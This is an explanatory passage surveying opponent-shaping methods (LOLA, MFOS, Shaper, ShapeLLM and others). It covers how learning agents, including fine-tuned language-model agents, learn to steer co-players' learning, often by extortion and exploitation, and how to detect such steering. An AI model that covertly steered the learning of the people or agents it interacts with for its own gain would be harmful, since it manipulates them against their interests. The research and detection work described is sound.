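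Predicting a co-player's learning is not enough to produce cooperation. LookAhead, an older algorithm, uses the direct and look-ahead terms without the shaping term. According to *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), it ends up defecting unconditionally.

The reciprocity example shows what the shaping term adds. The agent's payoff there is −2 + 2p − b − p(a − b). Suppose a, b and p are all 0.5 and the learner's step size is 0.05. The direct term is −0.5 for both a and b, since the agent saves a point whenever it defects, so a naive agent would cut both at the same rate. The shaping term is +0.2 for a and −0.2 for b, which brings the totals to −0.3 and −0.7. The agent still becomes less cooperative, but it cuts b faster than a, so its degree of reciprocity rises.

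In the iterated prisoner's dilemma with exact gradients, Foerster and colleagues found that two LOLA agents averaged −1.04 per round, which is close to full cooperation. When a LOLA agent met a naive learner, it averaged −1.28 and the learner −1.54. The payoff formula from the first section implies that the naive learner cooperated about 63% of the time and the LOLA agent about 55%. Naive learners almost never cooperate with each other, so replacing a naive partner with a LOLA agent had a large effect on what the learner learned.

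### Influence and the incentive to use it

The shaping term is the product of two factors and measures the agent's incentive to use its influence on the learner. The first factor, η × ∂²W/∂x∂y, is how much the learner's next step changes when the agent's parameters change, and this factor alone measures update influence. The second factor, ∂V/∂y, is how much the agent gains when the learner's parameters change.

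In the reciprocity example, the influence factor for a is 0.1. Raising a from 0 to 1 turns constant defection into tit-for-tat, which changes the learner's update by 0.1, the same figure as in the first section. The two figures match exactly because the learner's gradient is linear in a and b. When the gradient is not linear, the factor describes only small changes around the agent's current policy. Comparing two very different policies then requires computing the learner's update under each and subtracting.

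The table gives the factors for three games, leaving out the step size η:

| Game and agent's policy | Influence on the learner's step | Agent's gain from a change in the learner | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot prisoner's dilemma, any policy | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Matching pennies, heads half the time | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Matching pennies, heads three quarters of the time | −4 | 1 | −4 |
| Reciprocity example, coin flips (effect of a) | 2 | 2 | 4 |

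In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, if the agent cooperates with probability q and the learner with probability p, the learner's payoff is −2 + 2q − p. The slope of this payoff in p is −1 for every q, because defecting always gains the learner 1 point. The agent would gain 2 points if the learner switched from defection to cooperation, but no choice of q can move the learner toward cooperation. In the repeated game, the agent can move the learner toward cooperation because it can respond differently to cooperation and defection.

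In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The agent wins a point from the learner if the choices match and loses one if they differ. If the agent plays heads with probability q and the learner with probability p, the agent's payoff is (2q − 1)(2p − 1) and the learner's is the negative of that. The slope of the learner's payoff in p is −2(2q − 1). This slope falls by 4 for each unit increase in q, so the influence factor is never zero.

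The agent's gain from a change in the learner is 2(2q − 1), which is zero when the agent plays heads half the time, because its expected payoff is then zero whatever the learner does. The shaping term is therefore also zero, even though the agent could still push the learner either way. Anyone who measured influence by the size of the whole term would wrongly conclude that the agent had none.

When q is not one half, the shaping term pushes it back towards one half. The agent could win more in the short run by favouring heads against a learner that also favours heads, but this would teach the learner to play tails. Foerster and colleagues found that in the repeated version of the game, LOLA agents settled on fifty-fifty play in nearly all runs, while naive learners ended up with predictable strategies that a co-player could exploit.

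### From one update to many

Looking ahead a single update is often not enough to show the benefit of influencing a learner. In the reciprocity example, if we count only the coin-flipping agent's payoff after a given number of the learner's updates and include all three terms, the agent's gradient for a is −0.25 after one update, zero after two and +0.25 after three. So the agent should cooperate less if it looks one update ahead, but more if it looks three ahead. Its influence on the learner accumulates with every batch, while the payoff it gives up by rewarding cooperation stays about the same.

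Kim, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, derived a gradient for any number of updates. Their method, Meta-MAPG, trains an agent's starting policy for the return it will collect while everyone learns. The starting parameters affect that return in three ways, and the gradient has a term for each:

- The current-policy term covers the agent's actions in the first batch.
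- The own-learning term covers the policies that the agent itself will reach by learning.
- The peer-learning term covers the policies that its co-players will reach by learning from games with it.

The peer-learning term serves the same purpose as LOLA's shaping term. An earlier method, Meta-PG, has the other two terms but not this one, so it treats the co-players' learning as something the agent can't affect. That was true in the experiments it was designed for, because the opponent had trained against itself beforehand, and after each encounter the program replaced it with a version that had one more step of the same training. In ordinary joint learning, the agent can affect how its co-players learn.

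Comparing Meta-MAPG with Meta-PG, which lacks the peer-learning term, shows how much the term helps an agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained with Meta-MAPG collected a total reward of 13.77 over a series of updates, against 6.13 for Meta-PG. With partners whose starting policies lay outside the training range, the totals were 11.12 and 7.60. Meta-PG agents defected from the start, and their partners soon did too. Meta-MAPG agents cooperated in the first batch, then took advantage of partners that were still trying to cooperate. In rock-paper-scissors, Meta-MAPG agents lost a little in the first two batches and won more later.

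Results also fell when Kim and colleagues removed the own-learning term, because an agent must change its own policy to profit from what its co-player is about to learn. The peer-learning term made little difference in a cooperative task, in which two agents controlled the front and back legs of one simulated running robot. The team-mate had previously learned to run the wrong way. Kim and colleagues attribute this result to the shared reward, which meant the team-mate was already changing in ways that helped the agent. An ablation like this measures how much an agent gains by taking its influence into account. A null result doesn't show that the team-mate would have learned the same thing alongside a different agent.

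*Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Riemer and colleagues, 2022) extends the horizon to infinity. Its method, FURTHER, maximises the average reward per step over an endless run, so its objective depends on the policies that the co-players finally settle into. It treats the co-players' policies as part of the state of the world, which the agent's actions can change. The agent estimates these policies, and how they are changing, from the actions it observes.

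In one test, an agent and a learner each scored only if they chose the same option. The agent preferred option B, but the learner preferred S and began with a habit of choosing it. The FURTHER agent kept choosing B and scored nothing until the learner's estimate of S's value fell below its estimate of B's. After that, it scored 2 points per round. An agent using a similar method that discounted later rewards often settled for S.

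In FURTHER, the estimated value of each action combines its immediate reward with its effect on what co-players later do, so there is no separate shaping term to measure. Isolating the influence would require recomputing that value with the updates the co-players would have made if the agent had behaved differently. The method also assumes that random noise in every agent's updates fades slowly, which makes the final outcome independent of the agents' initial policies. Under this assumption, a temporary influence on a learner does not affect the long-run average reward, however much it changed the learner at the time.

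### Beliefs and expectations in place of weights

Sane and colleagues prove that when a co-player updates any internal state by a differentiable rule, the agent's gradient splits into a direct term and a shaping term. If the state is the co-player's weights and the rule is a gradient step, the formula becomes LOLA. In their own method, Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping, the state is an observer's belief about the agent's hidden role, and the rule is Bayes' rule.

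Suppose an observer thinks there is a 40% chance that the agent is a spy. The agent then takes an action that spies take 60% of the time and loyal players 20% of the time. The observer's new estimate is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.12), or 67%. The agent's own policy sets how often it would take the action in each role, so it can calculate how a small policy change would alter the estimate. If the new estimate is b, it changes at a rate of b(1 − b) per unit change in the log-probability that a spy takes the action. This rate is 0.25 at even odds and only 0.01 when the observer is 99% sure, so the influence factor shrinks as the observer becomes more certain. The other factor comes from a network trained to predict the agent's return from the observers' beliefs.

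In Avalon, a game of hidden spies, agents without shaping won 34% of games. Agents that looked three belief updates ahead won 42%, and agents that looked one update ahead but modelled each observer's viewpoint separately won 56%. The opponents had trained alongside these agents, so the results may not hold against other opponents. Sane and colleagues also note that the observers need not follow Bayes' rule, since the belief exists only in the agent's model. Winning more often doesn't prove that the observers' own beliefs changed as the model predicted.

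*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) replaces the learning step with the assumption that a co-player picks each action with a probability that rises exponentially with the return it expects from that action. The agent can then influence the co-player by changing those expectations.

The method relies on advantages. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average in the same situation. The derivation has three steps:

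1. The agent's policy affects the return that the co-player expects from each action, and so affects the co-player's choices. This adds a shaping term to the ordinary policy gradient.
2. The agent estimates its effect on those expected returns from the co-player's advantages when the agent acts later on.
3. Grouping the results by the agent's actions gives a corrected advantage for each one.

The corrected advantage is

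agent's advantage now + βγ × (discounted sum of the agent's past advantages) × (co-player's advantage now)

where γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the correction. An ordinary policy-gradient program can use this figure in place of the usual one. It needs no second derivatives and no imagined update of the co-player.

For example, suppose cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +2 for the co-player, and βγ is 1. If the agent's past advantages add up to +1, the corrected figure is −1 + 2 = +1, and the agent becomes more likely to cooperate. If they add up to −1, the corrected figure is −1 − 2 = −3, and the agent becomes less likely to cooperate. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the correction works against the co-player's interests when things have recently gone badly for the agent. The Reciprocator's reward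 in the last section also multiplies a running score by an effect on the co-player. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained with Advantage Alignment learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat.

The method is practical for larger problems. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, add up the correction over several co-players and apply it to a simulation of companies and investors under climate risk. But the correction is a poor measure of influence, because Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues prove that it is zero at any Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. For example, two tit-for-tat players can be at such an equilibrium, even though replacing one of them with a constant defector would teach the other, if it is still learning, to defect.

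The published algorithm also applies the correction to both players. Their cooperation might therefore come partly from how the correction changes each player's own training, not only from how each player influences the other's training.

### The shaping term as a measuring instrument

LOLA's formula requires the co-player's parameters and return function. A deployed agent would rarely have these, but a researcher running a test often would, so the requirement hinders measurement less than use. Without the parameters, an agent has to fit a model of the co-player to the co-player's observed actions. In the Coin Game, about 80% of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour when they had access to each other's parameters, compared with about 60% when they used fitted models. Picking up coins indiscriminately would give 50%.

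The term also depends on how the learner stores its policy. Suppose the learner in the reciprocity example stores a number z and cooperates with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−z), as is common. Near p = 0.5, a small change in z changes p by a quarter as much. This factor of a quarter applies twice, once when the learner computes its gradient and again when its step in z changes p. With the same step size, switching from constant defection to tit-for-tat then moves p by about 0.006 in one batch, instead of 0.1. The smaller figure is correct if the learner does store its policy this way, but a researcher who can see only the learner's behaviour has to guess at its parameters.

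To demonstrate the problem, Zhao and colleagues applied a single LOLA update to pairs of neural networks that had the same structure and behavior but different weights. After the update, the networks in each pair had very different policies. In another test, they rewrote simple policies defined by five probabilities in different coordinates, without changing which policies were possible. LOLA reliably found tit-for-tat in the original coordinates but never in the new ones.

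The alternative, POLA, limits each update by how much it changes the policy rather than the parameters, and assumes that the co-player learns in the same way. In its ideal form, two agents that behave identically before an update also behave identically after it. The practical version only approximates this and usually needs many simulated games for each update. When used for measurement, POLA resolves the ambiguity by assuming a particular kind of learner. If the real learner takes plain gradient steps in its weights, the result will be consistent but may be wrong.

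The assumed learning rate also affects the combined LOLA gradient, because the shaping term is proportional to it. For the coin-flipping agent above, an assumed rate of 0.05 gave a gradient of −0.3 for a. With the same learner, an assumed rate of 0.15 gives +0.1, so the agent would start rewarding cooperation more instead of less.

Error can also come from assuming the wrong learning rule. LOLA assumes that its co-player is a naive learner, so when two LOLA agents play each other, each is wrong about the other. Willi and colleagues measured how far each agent's update was from the one it would have made if it had correctly anticipated the other's. In a simple two-player game, this error was 128 at an assumed learning rate of 1, 0.08 at a rate of 0.1, and about 0.00001 at a rate of 0.01. Assuming a co-player that itself expects to face a shaper, and so on to higher levels, reduced the error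 at a rate of 0.1 but greatly increased it at a rate of 1, to 131,072 at the sixth level. Lowering the learning rate reduces the error, but it also reduces the influence being measured.

These errors add up over a longer horizon. Sane and colleagues prove that the possible error in a predicted belief grows in proportion to the number of updates an agent looks ahead. In Rescue-the-General, a visually complex hidden-role game, their agents won 20.5% of games when they looked three updates ahead and 6.6% when they looked five ahead, compared with 10.1% without shaping. The three-update result varied widely between runs, so the drop at five updates is only rough support for the theory. Kim and colleagues found a related limit with Meta-MAPG, which generally did worse when agents learned from smaller batches, because noisier updates are harder to anticipate and influence.

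### Deleting the term does not remove the influence

An agent can still steer its co-players' learning after its designer deletes the shaping term from its objective. Without that term, training no longer gives the agent credit through it for changing what others learn. But a co-player's update still depends on the rewards it received while playing with the agent, and those depend on what the agent did, however it was trained. Even a hand-written tit-for-tat policy, which has no gradient, moves a learning co-player towards cooperation.

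Deleting the term can even increase the influence. Kim and colleagues illustrate the danger of ignoring it with a game in which the agent chooses a number x, its opponent chooses y, the agent's payoff is xy and the opponent's is −xy. Each player takes one gradient step, and the agent is trained for its payoff afterwards. Suppose the opponent starts at 1 and both step sizes are 0.5. The opponent then moves to 1 − 0.5x and the agent to x + 0.5. The results depend on which gradient the agent uses to choose its starting x:

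| Agent's training | Starting x | Change in the opponent | Agent's payoff after the updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Full gradient | 0.75 | −0.375 | 0.78 |
| Without the peer-learning term | 2 | −1 | 0 |

Without the peer-learning term, the agent's gradient is the opponent's next value, 1 − 0.5x. This stays positive until x reaches 2, so the agent keeps raising x without accounting for how doing so lowers the opponent's value. It ends up with more than twice as much influence as the agent trained on the full gradient, and a worse payoff than it had before training. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with randomly chosen opponents, where Meta-PG's performance got worse during training.

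Deleting the explicit shaping term may not remove the agent's incentive to steer its co-players' learning. FURTHER and Model-Free Opponent Shaping both give an agent that incentive without such a term.

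## Agents trained across a co-player's whole learning run

A designer can also make steering pay without any formula for influence, by rewarding an agent for everything it earns while its co-player learns. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, treat a whole learning run as one long game, which they call the meta-game. Each step of the meta-game is a full episode of the ordinary game:

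1. The shaper looks at both players' policies from the last episode and chooses its own policy for the next one.
2. The two players play the episode, and the shaper's return from it becomes its reward for that step.
3. The learner updates its policy to raise its own return.

In the matrix games, a run lasts 100 steps. The learner then starts again from a new random policy, and the training program adjusts how the shaper chooses policies to raise the shaper's total reward over a whole run. It makes these adjustments by trial and error, using either a genetic algorithm or PPO, a common policy-gradient method. MFOS therefore needs no second derivatives and no knowledge of the learner's update rule, although in these games it receives the learner's exact policy as input. It also optimizes over a much longer horizon than Meta-MAPG, which according to Lu and colleagues could handle only seven updates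 in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Extortion in the reciprocity example

The reciprocity example shows how much an agent can gain this way. If the agent never cooperates after a defection, so that b = 0, the average payoffs are

- agent: −2 + p(2 − a)
- learner: −2 + p(2a − 1)

The learner's payoff rises with p whenever a is even slightly above one half, so the learner learns to cooperate in every round. With a = 0.51, a fully cooperative learner gets −1.98, barely better than if both players always defected, and the agent gets −0.51. As a falls towards one half, these payoffs approach −2 and −0.5. Under mutual cooperation, each player would get −1.

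This is extortion. Relative to the −2 that each player gets from mutual defection, the agent gains (2 − a)/(2a − 1) points for each point the learner gains. That ratio is 1 for tit-for-tat, 7 for a = 0.6 and about 75 for a = 0.51. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that some fixed strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, called zero-determinant extortion strategies, enforce a linear relation of this kind whatever the other player does.

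The co-player also learns more slowly when the margin is small. With the earlier step size of 0.05, a learner that starts at p = 0.5 needs ten batches to become a full cooperator against tit-for-tat, but 500 against an agent with a = 0.51. The best fixed policy therefore depends on the length of the run. Over 100 batches, with b = 0, it is a = 0.64.

An agent that can change its policy during the run does better still. For example, it could play tit-for-tat for ten batches, until the learner always cooperates, and then alternate between batches of constant defection and tit-for-tat. Each defection batch earns the agent 0 and lowers p to 0.95, and each tit-for-tat batch earns it −1.05 and brings p back to 1.

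| Agent's plan over 100 batches | Agent's average payoff | Learner's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Constant defection | −1.95 | −2.03 |
| Tit-for-tat | −1.03 | −1.03 |
| Best fixed policy (a = 0.64, b = 0) | −0.76 | −1.75 |
| Tit-for-tat, then alternation | −0.60 | −1.95 |

Once the alternation begins, the learner averages −2.025, which is worse than the −2 it could guarantee by always defecting. No fixed policy could hold a learner below −2 once the learner had found its best reply. The alternation does so because the learner is always adjusting to the batch that has just ended.

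### What MFOS learned to do

MFOS learned a similar strategy. Against a naive learner, it began with tit-for-tat and, once the learner was cooperative enough, switched back and forth between an extortion-like policy and defection. MFOS averaged −0.51 and the learner −2.14, so by the payoff formulas the learner cooperated in about 95% of rounds and MFOS in about 40%. LOLA averaged −1.30 against the same kind of learner. An agent that could choose its starting policy but then had to learn naively averaged −1.25, so most of MFOS's advantage came from what it did later in the run.

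Lu and colleagues also tested MFOS against a co-player that sees MFOS's next policy in advance and plays the best reply, which makes alternation useless. MFOS still averaged −0.71, using a policy close to zero-determinant extortion. A shaper can therefore profit from a learner that responds perfectly to each policy, as well as from a slow one.

These scores depend on how well the shaper's training went. The −0.51 came from PPO, while the genetic algorithm reached about −0.75. Zhou and colleagues reported −0.65 for the same pairing. Against LOLA, the genetic algorithm did better, with −0.73 to PPO's −1.03. Lu and colleagues reported the better result in each case, which is sensible for showing what a shaper can achieve, but a poor score might only mean that the shaper's training failed.

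*Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) describes exploitation as the common outcome of training MFOS against naive learners, and reciprocity as the outcome of training two MFOS agents to shape each other. To get reciprocity, Lu and colleagues first paired their agents with naive learners, then gradually replaced those learners with other MFOS agents. The trained pairs averaged −1.01 and mostly played tit-for-tat.

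### History and context

MFOS uses one policy to play the game and a second to direct the first. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) replaces both with a single recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. The method, called Shaper, keeps this memory through the learner's updates and resets it only when a new learner arrives.

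Khan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of information in this memory. History covers the current episode, and an agent needs it to reward or punish a recent move. Context covers earlier episodes and shows how the learner is changing.

They then froze the trained shapers and tested them on 20 newly initialised naive learners. In the prisoner's dilemma, Shaper averaged −0.1 per round and its learners −2.8. MFOS averaged −0.6 and its learners −2.3. The Good Shepherd, the method of Balaguer and colleagues, averaged −1.0 and its learners −1.3. It uses a fixed policy with a memory of at most one round. In matching pennies, Shaper scored 0.9 and the Good Shepherd scored zero, because a learner can adapt to any fixed policy between episodes.

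### ShapeLLM

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, applied the same idea to language models with a method called ShapeLLM. The machine-learning conference ICLR published a later version as Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2026). In the 2025 version, both players are copies of the small open model gemma-2-2b-it, fine-tuned with PPO. Each player's prompt contains the payoffs, the result of the last round and an instruction to answer with one letter. Any other answer brings a penalty.

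The shaper's prompt also includes a count of how often each outcome has occurred, which supplies the context. A trial has five episodes of 20 rounds, played in five parallel copies. The learner updates after every episode to raise its return from that episode, while the shaper updates only at the end of the trial to raise its total return over the trial. In the baseline, two PPO agents learn independently, each updating after every episode.

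The model's starting habits depend on which letters stand for the actions. Garcia Segura and colleagues searched all 325 pairs of capital letters for ones that would make the learner choose its first action (cooperate, heads or swerve) about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. The match was rough. The least cooperative learner in the prisoner's dilemma began by cooperating between 12% and 75% of the time, depending on the previous round. They trained a separate shaper for each kind of learner, with five random seeds. The average payoffs per round across the three kinds were:

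| Game | Shaper's highest possible payoff | Payoff the learner could guarantee | Two naive learners | Shaper | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 1 | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.97 | 0.04 |
| Matching pennies | 1 | 0 | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.98 | −0.98 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.02 |

All three shapers came close to the highest possible payoff, but the results mean different things.

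In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. Extortion works here when a is just above one third, which gives the shaper about 3.67 and the learner about 1. The shaper's 3.97 is more than extortion could yield, and the learner would have gained by defecting. The learner may have kept cooperating partly because it had too little evidence of this. Each update used 100 rounds, so a learner that cooperated 99.9% of the time would try defection only about once in ten updates.

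In matching pennies, a player that chooses at random can't lose on average. The learner lost almost every round, and the shaper's wins were evenly split between heads and tails. Because both players choose at the same time, the shaper could match the learner so reliably only if the learner's choices were predictable from earlier play.

In Chicken, by contrast, the learner's behaviour was correct, because swerving is the best reply to a player that always goes straight. If both players go straight, each gets −5, and if both swerve, each gets 2. If only one swerves, it gets 1 and the other gets 3. Two naive learners also end up with one going straight and the other swerving, so their average of 2.00 combines the winner's 3 and the loser's 1. Since a naive learner can also score 3 in a single run, the evidence of shaping is that the shaper won so consistently.

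A control experiment by Garcia Segura and colleagues shows how easily a starting advantage can look like shaping. They gave one of two naive learners a fuller record of the current episode, and in Chicken it averaged 2.60 to its partner's 1.38. When they changed the letters that stood for the partner's actions, which changed its starting habits, the better-informed learner scored 1.00 and its partner 3.00, so the apparent advantage had come from the starting point. ShapeLLM, by contrast, scored 2.99 against a learner with the changed letters.

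That control doesn't rule out every other explanation. In Chicken and in the main prisoner's dilemma experiment, the shaper's learning rate was a tenth of the naive learner's. In Chicken, an agent that changes slowly might win simply because its partner gives way first. An agent with the shaper's low learning rate but an ordinary one-episode reward would be a useful further comparison.

The final scores also come from pairs that trained together and then played 100 more games. They are good evidence of where each pair ended up, but weaker evidence that a finished shaper could teach a new learner. Khan and colleagues tested that more directly by using fresh learners. The results were fairly robust to wording, although presenting the prisoner's dilemma payoffs as a table lowered the shaper's score to 3.50 and raised the learner's to 0.53.

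#### Steering towards cooperation

ShapeLLM can also help the learner. In the stag hunt, players get 4 each if both hunt stag and 1 each if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that player gets nothing and the other gets 3. Two naive learners settled on hare in 90% of runs and averaged 1.30. With a shaper, both players averaged 3.96, so they hunted stag almost every time. The shaper had no reason to exploit its partner here, because each player does best when both hunt stag.

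Garcia Segura and colleagues then modified the prisoner's dilemma so that the shaper received 6 for mutual cooperation, and left the learner's payoffs unchanged. Two naive learners still ended in mutual defection. The shaper averaged 5.88 and its learner 2.86, close to the 6 and 3 of full cooperation. The learner could have earned 4 in a round by defecting, so the shaper had to make cooperation more rewarding for it over the episode. The researchers also considered giving the shaper the sum of both players' payoffs, but this shifted the equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates and the learner defects.

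### What a high return proves

An agent can earn a high return against a learner without changing what the learner learns. In the reciprocity example, suppose the learner has reached p = 1 and has stopped learning. A constant defector then earns 0 per round, the highest possible payoff, with no update influence. If the learner were still adjusting, constant defection would gradually destroy the cooperation that the defector profits from.

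Khan and colleagues tested this case by stopping the learner's updates after two episodes, which Shaper had not encountered in training. Shaper switched to the best reply, exploiting the frozen learner if it was cooperative and defecting in return if it was not. It averaged −0.8, compared with −1.25 for an agent without context, which kept using a shaping policy that no longer had any effect. Shaper earned the extra return after the stop by adapting to a learner it could no longer steer, but a test based on return alone would count this as better shaping.

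Their matching-pennies ablation raises a similar problem. It clears Shaper's memory between episodes, which removes context (memory of earlier episodes) but keeps history (memory of the current one). The paper's table labels this version as lacking history, but the text describes it as lacking context. When episodes lasted two rounds, the full agent scored 0.5 and the ablated one scored zero. When they lasted 100 rounds, both scored 0.5. Khan and colleagues take this to mean that a long enough history can replace context. But an agent with 100 rounds to play can also work out the learner's current habits early on and exploit them for the rest of the episode, without affecting what the learner does next. The ablation therefore shows which information the agent needs to win, but not how much of its score came from steering.

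A change in the learner's policy relative to a baseline is a better sign of steering. In ShapeLLM's prisoner's dilemma, the learner cooperated in nearly every round with the shaper and almost never with another naive learner, so the shaper's update influence is large when a naive co-player is the baseline. The same comparison also detects the shaper that earned 5.88 by rewarding cooperation, even though its learner did far better than the exploited one.

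#### The problem with the Coin Game

An agent can also earn a high return by preventing its co-player from learning. MFOS came close to doing this in Zhou and colleagues' version of the Coin Game. Khan and colleagues attribute the problem to a difference in skill. By the end of its training, a shaper moves around the grid expertly, while each new learner starts with no skill and may never reach a coin in time to learn from it.

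To check whether Shaper's high score came from shaping, Khan and colleagues trained new learners against an expert with no incentive to shape them, a fixed agent taken from a pair of trained naive learners. If new learners can't learn to collect coins against this expert, a shaper's high score in the same environment is hard to interpret. They could learn to do so once their view of the grid was always centred on themselves. Skill alone doesn't explain Shaper's advantage in this revised game, where Shaper averaged 4.63 per episode and its learner −3.35, compared with 0.70 for the fixed expert and −0.3 for its learner.

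The Coin Game's second flaw, which Zhou and colleagues also noted, is that the current position often reveals earlier moves. If both players and a coin are on the same square, one player has almost certainly just tried to take the other's coin. The only other explanation is that all three started there, which has a probability of 0.12% and can happen only at the beginning of an episode. An agent can respond to such clues without memory. The Good Shepherd's agent, which has almost no memory, scored 5.44 in the revised game, slightly more than Shaper. Success in the Coin Game is therefore poor evidence that an agent can track a co-player's learning.

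Khan and colleagues moved to a larger grid game in which players collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins before they interact. A player's mix of coins sets its probability of cooperating. Early in a run, Shaper picked up almost all the coins, especially the defect coins. Learners were left with mostly cooperate coins, got some reward from using them, and went on to collect more of them. Shaper steers the learner by controlling which behaviour it gets to practise, as well as by responding to that behaviour.

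This time the learner also benefited. Shaper averaged 22.4 points and its learner 21.5, while two naive learners averaged 5.6 each. The results barely changed when the learner kept training for 1,000 episodes. MFOS earned less than Shaper, at 15.5 points, but its learner earned more, at 23.9. The ranking of these agents therefore depends on whether it uses their own return, the learner's return or the gap between the two.

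### Known shapers as positive controls

Trained shapers can serve as positive controls for tests that detect steering, meaning cases where the effect is known to be present. Their training rewards steering, and the best experiments have confirmed the effect by comparing learners with and without them. If a test can't distinguish Shaper from a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, a negative result on an unfamiliar agent is little evidence that the agent doesn't steer.

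The confirmation is needed because training an agent to steer doesn't guarantee that it will, as Lee and colleagues found in the Coin Game. A good set of controls would also include shapers that help their learners, such as the ShapeLLM agents in the stag hunt, because a detector built only on exploitative agents might just be detecting unequal payoffs. The set should also include negative controls, which are agents that earn high returns without steering. One example is an agent that exploits a frozen learner. Another is the fixed expert from the Coin Game, which tests whether the detector responds to skill rather than influence.

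Researchers can also weaken a known shaper to see how small an effect the detector can find. In the reciprocity example, switching from the equalizer to tit-for-tat moves p by 0.05 in one batch. Estimating p from 1,000 rounds gives a sampling error of about 0.016, so the change should be visible. An extortioner with a = 0.51 and b = 0 moves p by only 0.001 per batch, far too little to see in one batch, but after 500 batches it produces the same full cooperation.

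Known shapers are less informative about agents that steer by accident. Training selected them because their influence increased their reward over a whole learning run, so their effects are likely to be strong and to benefit the shaper. Many also use context, so a detector could learn to look for behaviour that changes as the learner progresses. Such a detector would recognise Shaper but miss a fixed tit-for-tat policy, which turns the learner into a full cooperator without tracking its progress. The share of known shapers that a detector catches is therefore not an estimate of the share of accidental steerers it would catch.

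An agent that steers its co-players by accident may not benefit from it. In Kim and colleagues' two-number game, leaving out the peer-learning term increased the agent's influence but lowered its payoff. A detector trained on successful shapers to flag high returns would miss such an agent.

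## How far a learner or a population can be steered

A trained shaper's results show how much one agent influenced one kind of learner, and a better agent might have influenced it more. To judge whether an observed influence is large, one needs to know the most that any agent could have achieved. That limit depends partly on the learner, since a different kind might be harder to influence.

Game theorists have studied how much an agent can earn from a co-player whose learning algorithm has a mathematical guarantee. Researchers who study digital platforms have examined how much a firm can change its users' behaviour.

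### Regret and the Stackelberg value

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies an agent that plays the same game many times against a learner. The agent knows the game and can plan its moves around the learner's algorithm.

The guarantee concerns regret, which is how much more the learner would have earned by playing the single best action in every round, given the moves the agent actually made. An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on. Regret therefore ignores how the agent might have responded if the learner had played differently.

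Swap regret is how much the learner would have gained by choosing a substitute for each of its actions and using it wherever that action occurred. For example, the learner might replace Right with Mid in every round where it played Right, and keep its other moves. A no-swap-regret algorithm brings average swap regret down to zero, which is a stronger guarantee than bringing only ordinary regret down to zero.

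A mean-based algorithm rarely plays an action whose total payoff so far is clearly below the best total. Several popular no-regret algorithms are mean-based, including Multiplicative Weights and EXP3.

The benchmark for the agent is the Stackelberg value, the highest payoff it can get by committing to a strategy, possibly a randomised one, before the learner picks its best reply. This definition assumes that the learner breaks ties in the agent's favour.

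In the reciprocity example, we can treat each batch as one round and the probabilities a and b as the agent's commitment. The learner has a reason to cooperate only if a − b is at least one half. The agent's best commitment that meets this condition is a = 0.5 and b = 0, which gives the agent −0.5 when the learner always cooperates. The Stackelberg value is therefore −0.5, which is also the limit that extortion approaches.

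### What an agent can secure

Deng and colleagues proved that an agent can get arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner. The agent adjusts its Stackelberg strategy slightly, so that the intended reply is strictly the learner's best, and plays the adjusted strategy in every round. Any other reply then lowers the learner's payoff by a fixed amount, so a no-regret learner can choose one in only a vanishing share of rounds. In the reciprocity example, the agent can make this adjustment by setting a to 0.51, which lowers its own payoff by 0.01 per round.

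The proof assumes that the learner has no weakly dominated action, meaning an action that some other action matches or beats no matter what the agent does. Without this assumption, the agent might be unable to make the action it wants the learner to choose strictly better than the learner's other actions.

The agent also needs time. With a smaller adjustment, it gives up less payoff per round, but the learner also loses less from each mistake, so the same total regret allows more mistakes. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) shows that the agent's total shortfall from the Stackelberg value grows roughly as the square root of the product of the number of rounds and the learner's total regret. With 10,000 rounds and a regret of 100, the shortfall is about 1,000 points, or 0.1 per round, up to a constant factor.

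An agent can sometimes earn more than the Stackelberg value. Deng and colleagues proved that it can't do so by any lasting margin if the two players' payoffs always add up to the same total, if a no-regret learner has only two actions, or if the learner has no swap regret.

The learner in the reciprocity example has only two actions, so no plan can earn the agent more than −0.5 in the long run if the learner is no-regret. The last section's alternation between defection and tit-for-tat earns the agent −0.525 per round once it is under way, slightly less than the limit of extortion. But it also leaves the learner worse off, with −2.025 compared with about −2 under extortion. An agent can therefore harm a learner more while earning less itself.

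Matching pennies is a constant-sum game, so an agent can't keep winning on average against a no-regret learner. Yet the ShapeLLM agents of Garcia Segura and colleagues won almost every round, and their wins were split evenly between heads and tails. The learner would have roughly broken even against the same moves by always playing heads, so its regret was close to 1 point per round. It was therefore not a no-regret learner over the period tested, and these limits don't apply to it.

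### Earning more than the Stackelberg value

Deng and colleagues also constructed a game in which an agent can earn more than the Stackelberg value against any mean-based learner. Each cell gives the agent's payoff first, and 0.1 stands for any small positive number.

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
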